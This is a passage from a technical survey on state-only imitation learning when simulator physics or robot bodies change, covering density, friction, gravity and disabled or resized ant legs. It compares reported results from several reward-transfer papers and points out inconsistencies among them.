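A demonstrated movement is feasible for the learner if some allowed torques and contact forces balance the equation with the expert's $q$, $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ and the learner's parameters. The torques have to stay within the motors' limits. The ground can push but not pull, and its sideways force can be at most $\mu$ times its upward force, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of contact friction.

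The results below assume rigid contacts and torques that can vary continuously. But MuJoCo's contacts give slightly, and Hopper's policy holds each torque constant for a 0.008-second step. "Feasible" therefore means that the learner can reproduce a transition very closely, but not exactly.

### Density

Multiplying the density of every body part by $k$ multiplies $M$, $C$ and $g$ by $k$, because all three are proportional to mass. If we ignore joint friction, an expert movement that satisfied the equation with torques $\tau$ and contact forces $\lambda$ now satisfies it with $k\tau$ and $k\lambda$. The ground's sideways and upward forces grow by the same factor, so a foot that didn't slip before won't slip now. A heavier robot falls at the same rate as a lighter one, so the flight phases need no correction. The expert's whole path remains feasible as long as the motors can supply about $k$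 times the torque.

The factor is "about" $k$ because some of the torque has nothing to do with the density of the body. It overcomes joint friction, or turns the motor's own rotor, whose inertia MuJoCo represents with a setting called armature. If $\tau_0$ is this part of the torque, the learner needs

$$\tau' = k(\tau-\tau_0)+\tau_0 = k\tau-(k-1)\tau_0.$$

Suppose an expert uses 60% of the maximum torque at some moment, with 20 percentage points used to overcome friction and move the rotor. At double density the learner needs 100%, the most it can produce. If none of the expert's torque went to friction or the rotor, the learner would need 120%.

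If we ignore $\tau_0$, a transition stays feasible at double the density if the expert used no more than half its maximum torque. At 1.5 times the density, the threshold is two-thirds.

This result holds only if rotational inertia grows along with mass, as it does when density changes. If a program doubled each part's mass but not its inertia, the tilt row of the equation might no longer balance in flight, and the same leg movements would then rotate the torso by a different amount. This distinction matters when reading tests that describe the alteration as a change of "mass".

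A learner without enough torque can't solve the problem by moving more slowly. It could do so while standing, but a hop has to leave the ground at the right speed, and gravity sets the pace from then on. Imagine a leg that pushes the body upwards with a constant force $F$ over a distance $d$. The body of mass $m$ then rises a further

$$h = d\left(\frac{F}{m g_0}-1\right)$$

after take-off. If the force is three times the robot's weight, the robot rises by $2d$. At double density the same force is only 1.5 times the weight, so the robot rises by $0.5d$, a quarter as far. If the force was less than twice the original weight, the heavier robot can't leave the ground at all.

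### How close experts come to the torque limit

How severely doubling the density alters the task therefore depends on how hard the expert drove its motors. According to the Farama Foundation's Hopper page, each torque in an action must be between −1 and 1. Running all three motors at the limit reduces the reward by only 0.003 per step, compared with the 1 that Hopper earns per step for staying healthy. Training on this reward therefore barely discourages an expert from using high torque.

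In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Tim Seyde and colleagues observed that trained policies often favour motor actions at the edges of the allowed range. They replaced the usual policy with one that could choose only the extremes, which is known as "bang-bang" control. It performed about as well as the best methods on several standard simulated control tasks. They contrast these simulations with real robots, where energy use and wear affect the choice of controller.

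This is indirect evidence about the experts in altered-physics tests, because Seyde and colleagues didn't examine those policies. If these experts behave similarly, most of their transitions become infeasible at double density. Strictly, even a 1% increase in density would make a full-torque transition infeasible, though the learner would miss it by very little. Experimenters could easily report the share of steps on which an expert uses more than half its torque, because they still have the actions that state-only imitation withholds from the learner.

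Ant's default reward subtracts half the sum of the squared torques. Running all eight motors at the limit therefore lowers the reward by 4 per step, so the reward favors experts that use less torque. If the torque limit is the main obstacle, doubling the density should hurt performance less on Ant than on the other robots. In the tests by Gangwani and Peng, GAIfO's return at double density was below 450 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah but 3,667 on Ant, slightly above its return with unchanged physics. This fits the explanation, but a heavy four-legged robot may also do better because it is harder to tip over.

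### Friction in the joints

Joint friction appears in the equation as $D\dot q$. Multiplying it by $c$ adds $(c-1)D\dot q$ to the forces that the motors have to balance. Each part of this extra resistance acts on a joint with its own motor, which can cancel it exactly. The contact forces and the movement stay the same. As with density, only the torque limit can prevent this.

Simulators can also add dry friction to a joint. This friction resists motion with the same torque at any speed, and the motor can cancel it too. The result would fail only if the program added friction to the torso's own coordinates, which have no motors.

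Higher joint friction makes the torque limit restrict the learner in different parts of the motion than higher density does. Viscous friction grows with speed, so the motor needs the most extra torque when it is driving a joint that is already turning fast. When the motor is braking the joint, the added friction helps slow it, so the learner needs less torque. With lower friction, the learner needs less torque to drive the joint and more to stop it.

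Gangwani and Peng tripled joint friction. Suppose friction originally took up 5% of the maximum torque at a joint's highest speed. Tripling it adds 10 percentage points, so even at that speed the expert's transitions stay feasible if the expert used no more than 90% of the maximum torque. Friction would have to start at 25% for tripling it to be as restrictive as doubling the density. The severity of a 3× increase therefore depends largely on how large the friction was originally.

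An imitator may not find the necessary torques even when a movement is feasible. GAIfO's return on Ant fell to 380 with tripled joint friction, although performance on Ant had held up well with double density. Either friction already took up much of Ant's available torque, or the learner failed to find a movement that was physically possible.

### Gravity

Changing gravity makes some transitions infeasible at any torque. While the robot is airborne, $\lambda$ is zero, and its centre of mass accelerates downwards at $g_0$ whatever its limbs do. In one 0.008-second step, Hopper's centre of mass loses about 0.078 m/s of upward speed under normal gravity and 0.039 m/s under half gravity, so an expert and a learner that start the step in the same airborne state but under different gravity end it with different vertical speeds.

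The small gap of 0.039 m/s per step adds up. After 0.3 seconds in the air, the two robots' vertical speeds differ by about 1.5 m/s and their heights by 22 centimetres. The imitating robot can therefore nearly match each demonstrated transition but cannot come close to reproducing the whole flight.

Comparing single states instead of pairs doesn't remove the problem entirely. Let $z$ be the height of the centre of mass above its take-off point, $v$ its vertical speed, and $v_e$ and $v_l$ the take-off speeds of the expert and the learner. Then

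$$v^2=v_e^2-2g_0z \quad\text{(expert)}, \qquad v^2=v_l^2-g_0z \quad\text{(learner at half gravity)}.$$

The two sides are equal only at $z=(v_e^2-v_l^2)/g_0$, so in each hop the learner can match the expert's height and vertical speed together at one height at most, once on the way up and once on the way down. It can choose that height by changing its take-off speed.

While the foot is on the ground, the contact force can make up for some of the change in gravity. If the expert accelerates forwards at 4 m/s² without accelerating up or down, the ground has to supply a horizontal force of about 0.41 times the upward force under normal gravity, and 0.82 times under half gravity. A grip that was sufficient before may therefore fail. The ground can only push, so under half gravity the robot also can't copy any part of the movement where the expert's centre of mass accelerates downwards at more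 than 4.9 m/s² with its foot still in contact. A movement within both limits may still tip the robot over, because with less weight on the foot, the contact force may need to act beyond the foot's edge.

### The same postures in slow motion

At half gravity, the learner can still go through all of the expert's postures in order if it moves more slowly. Suppose it moves $r$ times as fast as the expert. Velocities scale by $r$ and accelerations by $r^2$, so the first two terms of the equation scale by $r^2$. If gravity also scales by $r^2$, so does the third term. Without joint friction or springs, the equation then balances when torques and contact forces scale by $r^2$ too.

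For half gravity, $r = 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The path takes $\sqrt2$ times as long, about 41% longer, and needs half the torque. Joint friction falls only to $r$ times the expert's, so the learner has to add a torque of $(r-r^2)D\dot q$, or 0.21 times the expert's joint friction. HalfCheetah's joints also contain springs, whose force depends on posture and doesn't fall at all. The motors can correct for both if they stay within their limits.

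The same calculation gives the following figures for other levels of gravity, again ignoring joint friction and springs.

| Gravity | Time for the same path | Velocities | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 3.16× | 0.32× | 0.1× |
| 0.5× | 1.41× | 0.71× | 0.5× |
| 1.5× | 0.82× | 1.22× | 1.5× |
| 2× | 0.71× | 1.41× | 2× |
| 5× | 0.45× | 2.24× | 5× |

Low and high gravity both change the timing, but low gravity leaves plenty of torque in reserve, while high gravity requires more. At five times gravity, the learner can't follow the expert's path, even at the new speed, if the expert used more than a fifth of its maximum torque. A gravity multiplier of 2 is therefore much more restrictive than one of 0.5, although both change gravity by a factor of two. Doubling the robot's density doubles its weight, as doubling gravity does, but the denser robot still falls at the original rate.

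The slow-motion path matches the expert's postures but not its velocities. These robots' states include velocities, so a discriminator on single states can distinguish the two gaits even if the learner reproduces every posture perfectly. Removing the velocities would hide the difference, but then the discriminator couldn't distinguish forward from backward motion, as in the circle example. A discriminator on pairs of consecutive postures could, but it would also detect the difference in speed, because the learner moves less from one state to the next.

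Slow motion also lowers the return. The Hopper expert described earlier had a return of 3,675. If its episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps, 1,000 of that came from staying healthy and about 2,675 from forward speed, ignoring the tiny torque penalty. A perfect imitation at 71% of the speed would receive the same 1,000 for staying healthy but only about 1,890 for speed, for a total of roughly 2,890, or 79% of the expert's return. An imitator with a higher return at half gravity must have moved faster than this slow-motion copy, so it can't have reproduced the expert's postures at the physically consistent speed throughout.

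The expert's original torques don't work for either the old path or the slow one. Gangwani and Peng found that an Ant policy trained under normal gravity transferred poorly to half gravity.

Altering gravity means editing one line of the simulator's model file. *RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) describes how the ODRL benchmark halves gravity by changing its vertical component from −9.81 to −4.905. ODRL changes only the strength of gravity, not its direction (*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Tilting gravity would be much like putting the robot on a slope, and would test its balance differently.

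### Friction on the ground

Contact friction limits the contact forces $\lambda$ rather than adding a separate term to the equation. The ground's sideways force can't exceed $\mu$ times its upward force. If the expert's foot never slipped and the learner's ground still provides enough grip, the same torques produce exactly the same movement, so the recorded actions remain correct. If a push needs more grip than the learner's ground provides, the foot slips and no torque can produce the demonstrated movement.

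A push at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical requires a friction coefficient of at least $\tan\theta$, which is 0.58 at 30 degrees and 1.0 at 45 degrees. Won and colleagues report that in ODRL's model of Hopper at half friction, the foot's coefficient falls from 2.0 to 1.0, while those of the torso, thigh and leg fall from 0.9 to 0.45. This reduces the foot's maximum push angle from 63 to 45 degrees, but an ordinary hop may never need more than 45. The other three coefficients matter only if those parts touch the ground, and by then Hopper has usually fallen and the episode has ended.

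The floor also has a friction coefficient. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the engine by default uses the larger of the two coefficients when two surfaces touch, unless the model gives one surface a higher priority. Lowering the robot's coefficient therefore has no further effect once it is below the floor's. If a foot with a coefficient of 2.0 stands on a floor with 0.8, the contact's coefficient is 2.0. Halving the foot's coefficient lowers the contact's to 1.0, but cutting the foot's to 0.2, a tenth of its original value, lowers the contact's only to 0.8. A "0.1×" test that leaves the floor unchanged can therefore reduce friction by much less than a factor of ten.

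The rule also affects tests that vary several surfaces at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tested Hopper with eight combinations of high and low friction on the floor, torso, thigh, leg and foot, with the two levels labelled as coefficients of 1.3 and 0.7. If these are the actual coefficients and the default rule applies, friction between the foot and the floor is 0.7 only in the two tests where both have the low value. It is 1.3 in the other six, so the eight tests cover only two distinct conditions as long as only the foot touches the floor.

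Raising contact friction should do no harm to a gait in which the feet never slip, since it only relaxes a limit. The results of Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOBODY*, suggest that real simulated gaits aren't so tidy. One of their baselines is IQL, a reinforcement learning method that learns from fixed recordings. They trained it on about a million recorded transitions from the default environment and 5,000 from the altered one, with no adjustment for the difference in dynamics. Its normalised scores at two levels of contact friction were:

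| Robot | 0.5× friction | 5× friction |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 69.8 | 45.0 |
| Ant | 59.3 | 7.8 |
| Walker2d | 66.3 | 5.4 |
| Hopper | 23.6 | 7.9 |

IQL most likely collapsed at five times the friction because the feet slide in the default recordings. The ground resists a sliding foot with a force of $\mu$ times the upward force on it, so a foot that used to skid on landing now meets up to five times the resistance and may trip the robot. If the feet had never slid, nearly all the recorded transitions would still be correct at the higher friction, and IQL should have performed well.

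Other explanations are possible. The normalised score uses a different reference policy at each of the two levels, but the reference return would have had to rise roughly twelvefold to explain the fall on Walker2d by itself. Small errors may also build up faster on a high-grip surface. The recordings came from policies trained to about half of expert performance, and a better expert might slide less. Counting how often each demonstrator's feet slip would show how far the no-slip analysis applies to it.

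### Two different tests called "friction"

I2L and AILO were tested with altered joint friction, while ODRL alters contact friction. Papers often call both simply "friction", but the two changes have little in common.

| | Joint friction | Contact friction |
|---|---|---|
| What it resists | rotation inside the joints | sliding between the robot and the ground |
| Place in the equation | the term $D\dot q$ | the limit on $\lambda$ |
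| Effect of raising it | driving a joint takes more torque | the foot can push at a greater angle, but a sliding foot meets more resistance |
| Effect of lowering it | driving takes less torque and braking takes more | steep pushes make the foot slip |
| Can torque restore the expert's movement? | yes, up to the torque limit | no, if the movement needs more grip than is available |

Ranking I2L's "3× friction" between ODRL's "2×" and "5×" by severity would therefore be meaningless. A method could handle one kind of friction well and fail on the other, because stiff joints require stronger torques along the same path, while a slippery floor may require a different path.

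### Different dynamics with the same path

Two environments can have very different dynamics and still allow the same movement. When density is doubled, almost every action leads to a different next state, but most of the expert's transitions may still be feasible. Methods that measure the difference in dynamics therefore don't necessarily measure feasibility.

MOBODY is based on the observation that the robot needs different actions in the two environments to reach the same next state. It encodes the action with a separate network for each environment, then uses a shared network to predict the next state from that encoding. The observation holds for changes in density and joint friction within the torque limit, but not for a robot in flight under altered gravity, where no action leads to the expert's next state. MOBODY can still learn to predict such a flight, because its action networks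 also receive the current state and can adjust for the different rate of fall, but this doesn't make the expert's next state reachable.

Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take into account that the mismatch may be larger in some states than in others. The physics supports this. Gravity rules out airborne transitions, higher density rules out those that need high torque, and low contact friction affects steep pushes. Their method, LoDADA, does the following with recordings from a source and a target environment:

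1. It groups the target transitions by the state they end in and assigns each source transition to the nearest group, discarding those that are too far from any group.
2. In each group, a classifier learns to tell source state-action pairs from target ones.
3. The method uses the classifier's output to estimate how much the dynamics differ in that group.
4. It keeps more source transitions from the groups where the estimated difference is small.

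This filter suits reinforcement learning from recorded data, where a source action that has a different effect in the target environment can mislead the policy. For state-only imitation, it could discard useful demonstrations. Suppose the source robot goes from $s$ to $s'$ with 30% of its maximum torque, and the target robot, at double density, needs 60%. The classifier can tell the two actions apart, so the estimated difference is large and the filter tends to drop the source transition. But a state-only imitator never uses the source action, and its own motors can take it from $s$ to $s'$.

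## Disabling joints and resizing limbs

Under altered gravity, mass or friction, the learner still has the expert's body, so its feet are in the same places as the expert's when torso height, tilt and joint angles match. But a learner with a joint that can't turn is unable to take most of the expert's postures, and a shorter limb puts the foot in a different place at the same joint angles. Extra torque can make up for higher density, and a slower gait can partly make up for lower gravity, but neither lets the learner take a posture that its body doesn't allow.

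### Locked joints and dead motors

A "disabled" joint can mean two things. In the first, the motor doesn't work but the joint still swings freely, so every posture remains possible. The joint's row in the equation of motion then has no motor torque, like the rows for the torso. While the leg is in the air, the learner can reproduce the expert's movement only at moments when the expert used no torque at that joint. When the foot is on the ground, the learner has a little more freedom, because a robot with several feet can shift its weight off that leg. The "broken source" robots in the DARAIL tests had disabled joints of this kind.

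In the other, the joint locks and can't turn. Ant has two joints in each leg, and its 27-number state includes an angle and a velocity for every joint. Locking two legs fixes four angles and sets four velocities to zero, so 8 of the 27 numbers never change. The learner can match an expert state only if the same four joints on the expert are all at the locked angles and momentarily still, which will almost never happen while the expert is running.

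Matching single states therefore doesn't solve the problem here. In the grid example, the learner could visit the expert's cells even though it couldn't make the expert's moves. An ant with locked legs can't even visit the expert's states, so a perfect discriminator would give it no reward whatever it did. Trained discriminators are less exact, but they can easily detect eight constant numbers. Experimenters could remove those numbers from the discriminator's input if they know in advance which joints have failed.

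A kinematic shift is milder than disabling a joint because the joint still turns, but through a smaller range. The effect depends on how much of the original range the expert used. If the expert's knee bends between 10 and 60 degrees, a new limit of 70 degrees changes nothing, while a limit of 30 removes more than half of the movement. The ODRL benchmark includes both kinematic shifts and changes in limb size.

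### The same angles on a shorter leg

Consider a leg in a vertical plane with a thigh of length $l_1$ and a shin of length $l_2$. If the thigh is at angle $\theta_1$ from the vertical and the knee bends by $\theta_2$, the hip's height above the foot is

$$H = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Suppose the expert's thigh and shin are each 40 cm long, with the thigh pointing 30 degrees forward and the shin 30 degrees back. The expert's hip is then 69 cm above its foot. If the learner's shin is only 20 cm long, the same angles put its hip 52 cm above its foot. If the learner matches both the expert's hip height and its joint angles, the learner's foot is 17 cm off the ground.

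The two robots' state vectors are identical, but the expert is standing and the learner is in the air. The learner's leg is only 60 cm long, too short to reach the ground from that height even when straight, so the learner can visit this state only in mid-jump. One step later, the expert's hip is still supported while the learner's is falling, so the learner can't reproduce the expert's transition.

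Lengthening the shin to 80 cm makes the expert's state unreachable for the learner, because the same joint angles and hip height would put the foot 35 cm below the floor. Shortening and lengthening a limb by the same factor are therefore not equally severe changes. A discriminator that compared foot positions instead of joint angles would avoid some of this mismatch, but the standard state vectors use angles.

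Resizing a limb usually changes its mass too. If a limb keeps its thickness and density, its mass is proportional to its length, and its resistance to swinging about the joint is proportional to the cube of its length. Doubling the length therefore makes the limb eight times harder to swing.

The environment's rules for ending an episode can make the task harder after a limb is resized. A Hopper episode ends when the torso sinks to a height of 0.7, a limit that suits the original leg. If researchers shorten the leg without lowering the limit, a normal stance could count as a fall.

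### The disabled ant

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced a reward-transfer test that several later papers adopted. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a healthy ant, learned a reward from its demonstrations, and used that reward to train a new policy on an ant with its two front legs altered. Because the test transfers a reward, the learner doesn't have to match the expert's states on its new body. Their project page describes the legs as "disabled and shortened", which could mean either locked joints or dead motors.

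The healthy ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant had to turn first and then crawl with its hind legs, a movement that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. The learned reward therefore had to capture the expert's goal of travelling in a particular direction without requiring the expert's gait.

All the methods used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. The figures are averages of five runs on the disabled ant.

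| Method | What the researchers transferred | Return |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the true reward | nothing (reference return) | 315.5 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL with a state-only reward | reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL with a state-action reward | reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL | finished policy | −58.8 |

State-only AIRL was the only method that made the disabled ant move forward, and its return was 41% of the reference return. A proper normalised score would require the return of a random policy on this body. Using the transferred GAIL policy's return instead gives AIRL a score of about 51. On the ant, the learned reward did about half as well as the true reward, although Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as "optimal or near-optimal".

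The alternatives in the table are weak baselines. GAN-GCL, an earlier method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories, imitated even the healthy ant poorly, with a return of 460.6 against the expert's 1,537.9, so its failure on the disabled ant is weak evidence about transfer. GAIL did well on the healthy ant, but its policy got no training on the disabled one, while AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy there from scratch. A fairer comparison would train GAIL-S or GAIfO on the disabled ant with the original demonstrations. Without it, the test shows that a learned reward transfers better than a finished policy, but not that learning a reward is better than imitating directly on the new body.

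Fu and colleagues also changed two things at once by both shortening and disabling the ant's front legs. An ant with short but working front legs might still run, and one with full-length disabled legs might drag them. Testing each change separately would show which one forces the new gait.

### Why a state-only reward might transfer

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the reward becomes

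$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't influence. Researchers call this reward shaping.

Shaping becomes a problem when the learned reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state. Such a reward can still include $\Phi(s')$, because $s'$ can be predicted from $s$ and $a$ under the expert's physics. When the physics change, that prediction is wrong and the shaping terms no longer cancel.

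Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for a step that starts in A and −1 for a step that starts in B. A learned reward of +1 for choosing $a$ in S and −1 for choosing $b$ produces the same behaviour. If the two actions' effects are swapped, the learned reward is still higher for $a$, which now leads to B, so the policy receives a true reward of −1 on every loop. A reward attached to states A and B would still work.

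AIRL therefore learns two functions. Its discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

and trains towards 1 on expert data, the opposite of the earlier convention. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward that the researchers transfer. In a deterministic world where the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof also requires that a chain of shared predecessors link all states, where two states share a predecessor if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

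They checked this in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and it still produced the best policy after they replaced the transition rule. A state-action version did only slightly better than random actions under the new rule.

The ant satisfies the theorem's conditions less well. Demonstrations of a running gait cover a tiny part of the ant's possible states, so they barely constrain the reward for the crawling postures that the disabled ant needs. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the learned reward ranks actions correctly in every state.

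Fu and colleagues made $g$ a linear function of the state in their robot experiments, which may have helped. The ant's state includes its forward velocity, so a linear reward can express "move forward" with a single large weight, and such a reward has little capacity to encode details of the healthy gait. They don't report a comparison of linear and non-linear rewards on the disabled ant, so it isn't clear how much of the transfer comes from this choice.

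### The missing torque penalty

The ant's true reward penalises large torques, so it also violates the theorem's assumption that reward depends only on the state. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) argue in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this explains why state-only AIRL stays so far below the reference return. They report that ants trained on a state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

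Their method, EAIRL, learns a reward that depends on states and actions. To prevent the problem that Fu and colleagues identified, it replaces the free function $h$ with an estimate of "empowerment", which measures how strongly the robot's choice of action influences its next state. EAIRL also trains the policy to reach states with high empowerment, which is meant to keep it from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

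Qureshi and colleagues ran five trials on a "crippled" ant with its front two legs disabled. They also report how well each method imitated the expert on a healthy ant. Dividing each return by the return of a policy trained on the true reward for the same body gives:

| Method | Healthy ant | Crippled ant |
|---|---|---|
| EAIRL | 641.1 (69%) | 348.4 (81%) |
| AIRL with a state-action reward | 645.9 (69%) | 46.1 (11%) |
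| AIRL with a state-only reward | 271.3 (29%) | 175.5 (41%) |
| True reward | 935.1 | 432.7 |

State-only AIRL reached 41% of the reference return, the same share as in the original test. State-action AIRL did well on the healthy ant and badly on the crippled one, as expected from Fu and colleagues' theory.

How much EAIRL's lead grows when the ant is crippled depends entirely on the baseline. EAIRL leads state-only AIRL by 40 percentage points on both the healthy and the crippled ant, so that lead is roughly unchanged. It has no lead over state-action AIRL on the healthy ant but leads by 70 points on the crippled one. The comparison between ants is approximate because the healthy-ant figures describe policies trained during imitation, while the crippled-ant figures describe new policies trained on a finished reward. Still, it suggests that EAIRL imitates as well as a state-action reward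 and transfers better, but doesn't handle altered bodies better than a state-only reward does.

The torque explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested directly by adding the known torque penalty to the state-only reward and retraining the crippled ant. If the missing penalty explains the gap, the return should rise close to the reference. Reporting forward speed and the torque penalty separately would also help distinguish an ant that moves fast but wastes torque from one that barely moves.

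### A copied score and a failed reproduction

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, used the disabled ant to test a method that learns a reward without an adversarial game. Their program trains a policy on a reward $r_\theta(s)$, compares the policy's state distribution $\rho_\theta$ with the expert's $\rho_E$, and adjusts the reward's parameters $\theta$ to bring the two together. For an imitator that maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, the gradient of the mismatch $L$ between the two distributions is

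$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_\tau\big(M(\tau),\ \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along a trajectory $\tau$, and $M(\tau)$ is the sum of $h(\rho_E/\rho_\theta)$ over the states in that trajectory. $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, $T$ is the episode length, and the covariance is over the policy's trajectories. $h$ is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen measure of mismatch. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward for trajectories whose states the expert visits more often than the policy does.

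A new policy should be able to learn from the finished reward. Ni and colleagues first tested this on a healthy ant, where new policies trained on the f-IRL reward reached 82% of the expert's return. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and MaxEnt IRL, an older baseline method, scored 145.5, which are 45% and 46% of the 315.5 they list for the true reward. Changing the body therefore seems to reduce f-IRL's relative performance by nearly half, though the two ants are slightly different models and the number of demonstrations also differs.

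Ni and colleagues list AIRL's score as 130.3, which makes all three methods look similar. But they took this figure from Fu and colleagues, because their own AIRL runs couldn't match it. Several differences between the two sets of experiments make the comparison unreliable:

- Ni and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and usually needs much less practice than TRPO. Fu and colleagues used TRPO.
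- The 315.5 for the true reward is identical to Fu and colleagues' TRPO result. A policy trained on the true reward with SAC might score higher, in which case f-IRL's share of the achievable return is below 45%.
- Ni and colleagues' own version of AIRL failed on healthy robots too. With SAC, it reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and 1% or less on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, despite extensive tuning. They note similar difficulties in other papers, including *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019).

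One of the copied figures also appears to be wrong. Ni and colleagues give GAIL's policy-transfer score on the disabled ant as −29.9 and credit Fu and colleagues. In the original table, GAIL scores −58.8 on the ant and −29.9 on a different test, in which a point must get through a maze after a wall has moved. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since either score would mean that the ant failed to move forward.

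An appendix reports a much higher score for f-IRL, 232.5, or 74% of the reference. This score is from the best single seed in runs with up to 50 demonstrations, while the other methods' scores are the ones from the main table, so the comparison favours f-IRL. The number of demonstrations used for the main result is also unclear, because the appendix lists it as 16 in one place and 32 in another.

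### Amputated legs and doubled legs

*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) tested two altered bodies, AmputatedAnt, which has two shortened front legs, and BigAnt, which has all four legs doubled in length. OPIRL combines an AIRL-style discriminator with training on stored experience, so it needs less practice. Its reward depends on actions as well as states.

Hoshino and colleagues ran five seeds of each method and evaluated each over 20 episodes. The imitation methods DAC and OPOLO produce only a policy, so the researchers transferred the finished policies.

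| Method | AmputatedAnt | BigAnt |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, policy transfer | −39.4 ± 18.9 | −4.1 ± 25.0 |
| OPOLO, policy transfer | −47.2 ± 8.3 | −23.5 ± 13.4 |
| AIRL | −9.1 ± 33.0 | −42.8 ± 32.3 |
| f-IRL | 463.1 ± 113.6 | 554.4 ± 317.0 |
| OPIRL | 621.9 ± 5.0 | 2,024.1 ± 1,434.5 |
| True reward | 729.9 ± 9.1 | 5,419.4 ± 64.8 |

OPIRL reached 85% of the reference return on AmputatedAnt, compared with 63% for f-IRL. This 22-point lead does not necessarily show that OPIRL handles the altered body better, because it is well within the range of differences between the two methods on the healthy ant. There, OPIRL led f-IRL by 23 percentage points of the expert's return with one demonstration, trailed it by 8 points with four, and led it by 42 points with sixteen.

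AIRL's low scores are weak evidence about reward transfer, because it also failed on the healthy ant and so had no useful reward to transfer. With one demonstration, its return on the healthy ant was −44.0, compared with the expert's 4,875.1.

BigAnt's body is still able to run. The reference policy, trained on the true reward, earned more on BigAnt than the expert earned on a healthy ant. On AmputatedAnt, the reference return was only about 15% of the expert's, so amputation limits what the body can do far more. But OPIRL recovered only 37% of the reference return on BigAnt, and f-IRL recovered 10%.

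The geometry of longer legs may explain this. An ant with legs twice as long has to bend them further or carry its torso higher than the expert did. Both put it in states where the demonstrations didn't constrain the reward, and a reward that favors the expert's torso height could discourage the fastest gaits. AmputatedAnt needs only a slow crawl to come close to its reference return, and a reward that roughly favors moving forward may be enough to produce one.

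The results on BigAnt are also very uncertain. If the figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds, a 95% interval for OPIRL's average runs from about 240 to 3,800, so its apparent lead over f-IRL could be due to chance.

### The scores side by side

The papers on an ant with impaired front legs report these results:

| Source | Reference return | AIRL | Best learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
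| Fu and colleagues | 315.5 | 130.3 (41%) | AIRL, 130.3 (41%) |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 432.7 | 175.5 (41%) | EAIRL, 348.4 (81%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 315.5, same as Fu's | 130.3, copied | MaxEnt IRL, 145.5 (46%) |
| Hoshino and colleagues | 729.9 | −9.1 | OPIRL, 621.9 (85%) |

The reference return more than doubles between the first row and the last, so raw returns from different papers aren't comparable. f-IRL's return also varies, from 141.1 in its own paper to 463.1 in Hoshino and colleagues' tests. Percentages help, but they don't correct for differences in the ant model, the reinforcement learning algorithm or the amount of practice, so EAIRL's 81% and OPIRL's 85% don't establish which method is better. No row includes an imitator that practised on the impaired ant.

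The two highest percentages come from rewards that take actions as input, which is surprising given the case for state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues' theory shows that action-dependent rewards can't be guaranteed to transfer under every change in dynamics, but they may still transfer under a particular one.

### Discriminators that forget

A learned reward can also fail to train a new policy even when the body is unchanged. As the original policy improves, the discriminator gets fewer examples of bad behaviour and may forget how to recognise it. But a new policy starts out behaving almost randomly, so it needs a reward that distinguishes bad behaviour from slightly better behaviour.

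Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, showed this on HalfCheetah with unchanged physics. They saved GAIL's discriminator every five iterations and used each copy to score data from policies of varying quality. The final discriminators gave higher rewards to poor policies than to good ones. Fu and colleagues knew of the problem and mixed in data from the previous 20 iterations when training AIRL's discriminator, which reduces forgetting but doesn't remove it.

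Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, saves a copy of its discriminator every five iterations and averages the rewards from all the copies, about 100 over 500 iterations. It also passes the state and action through separate encoders, which are trained to remove information that would help predict the next state. This makes the reward less likely to depend on the expert's physics.

Their main transfer test changes gravity and leaves the body intact. They drew 20 gravity values between 5.3 and 18 m/s², or about 0.54 to 1.83 times normal, and picked one at random for each episode. Their main measure would also be useful for altered bodies. They train a new policy on the learned reward and report the share of updates that change the learned return and the true return in the same direction. For a reward unrelated to the true one, this share would be about half. On Ant, it was 91% for DARL, 57% for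 state-only AIRL and 26% for GAIL.

On the disabled ant, this measure could separate two explanations for a low return. If agreement is low, the learned reward favors the wrong behavior. If agreement is high, the reward is probably sound, and reinforcement learning has failed to find a good crawl. Retraining on the original body would provide another check, because a reward that can't train a new policy there can't be expected to work on the disabled ant.

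### Imitating directly on another body

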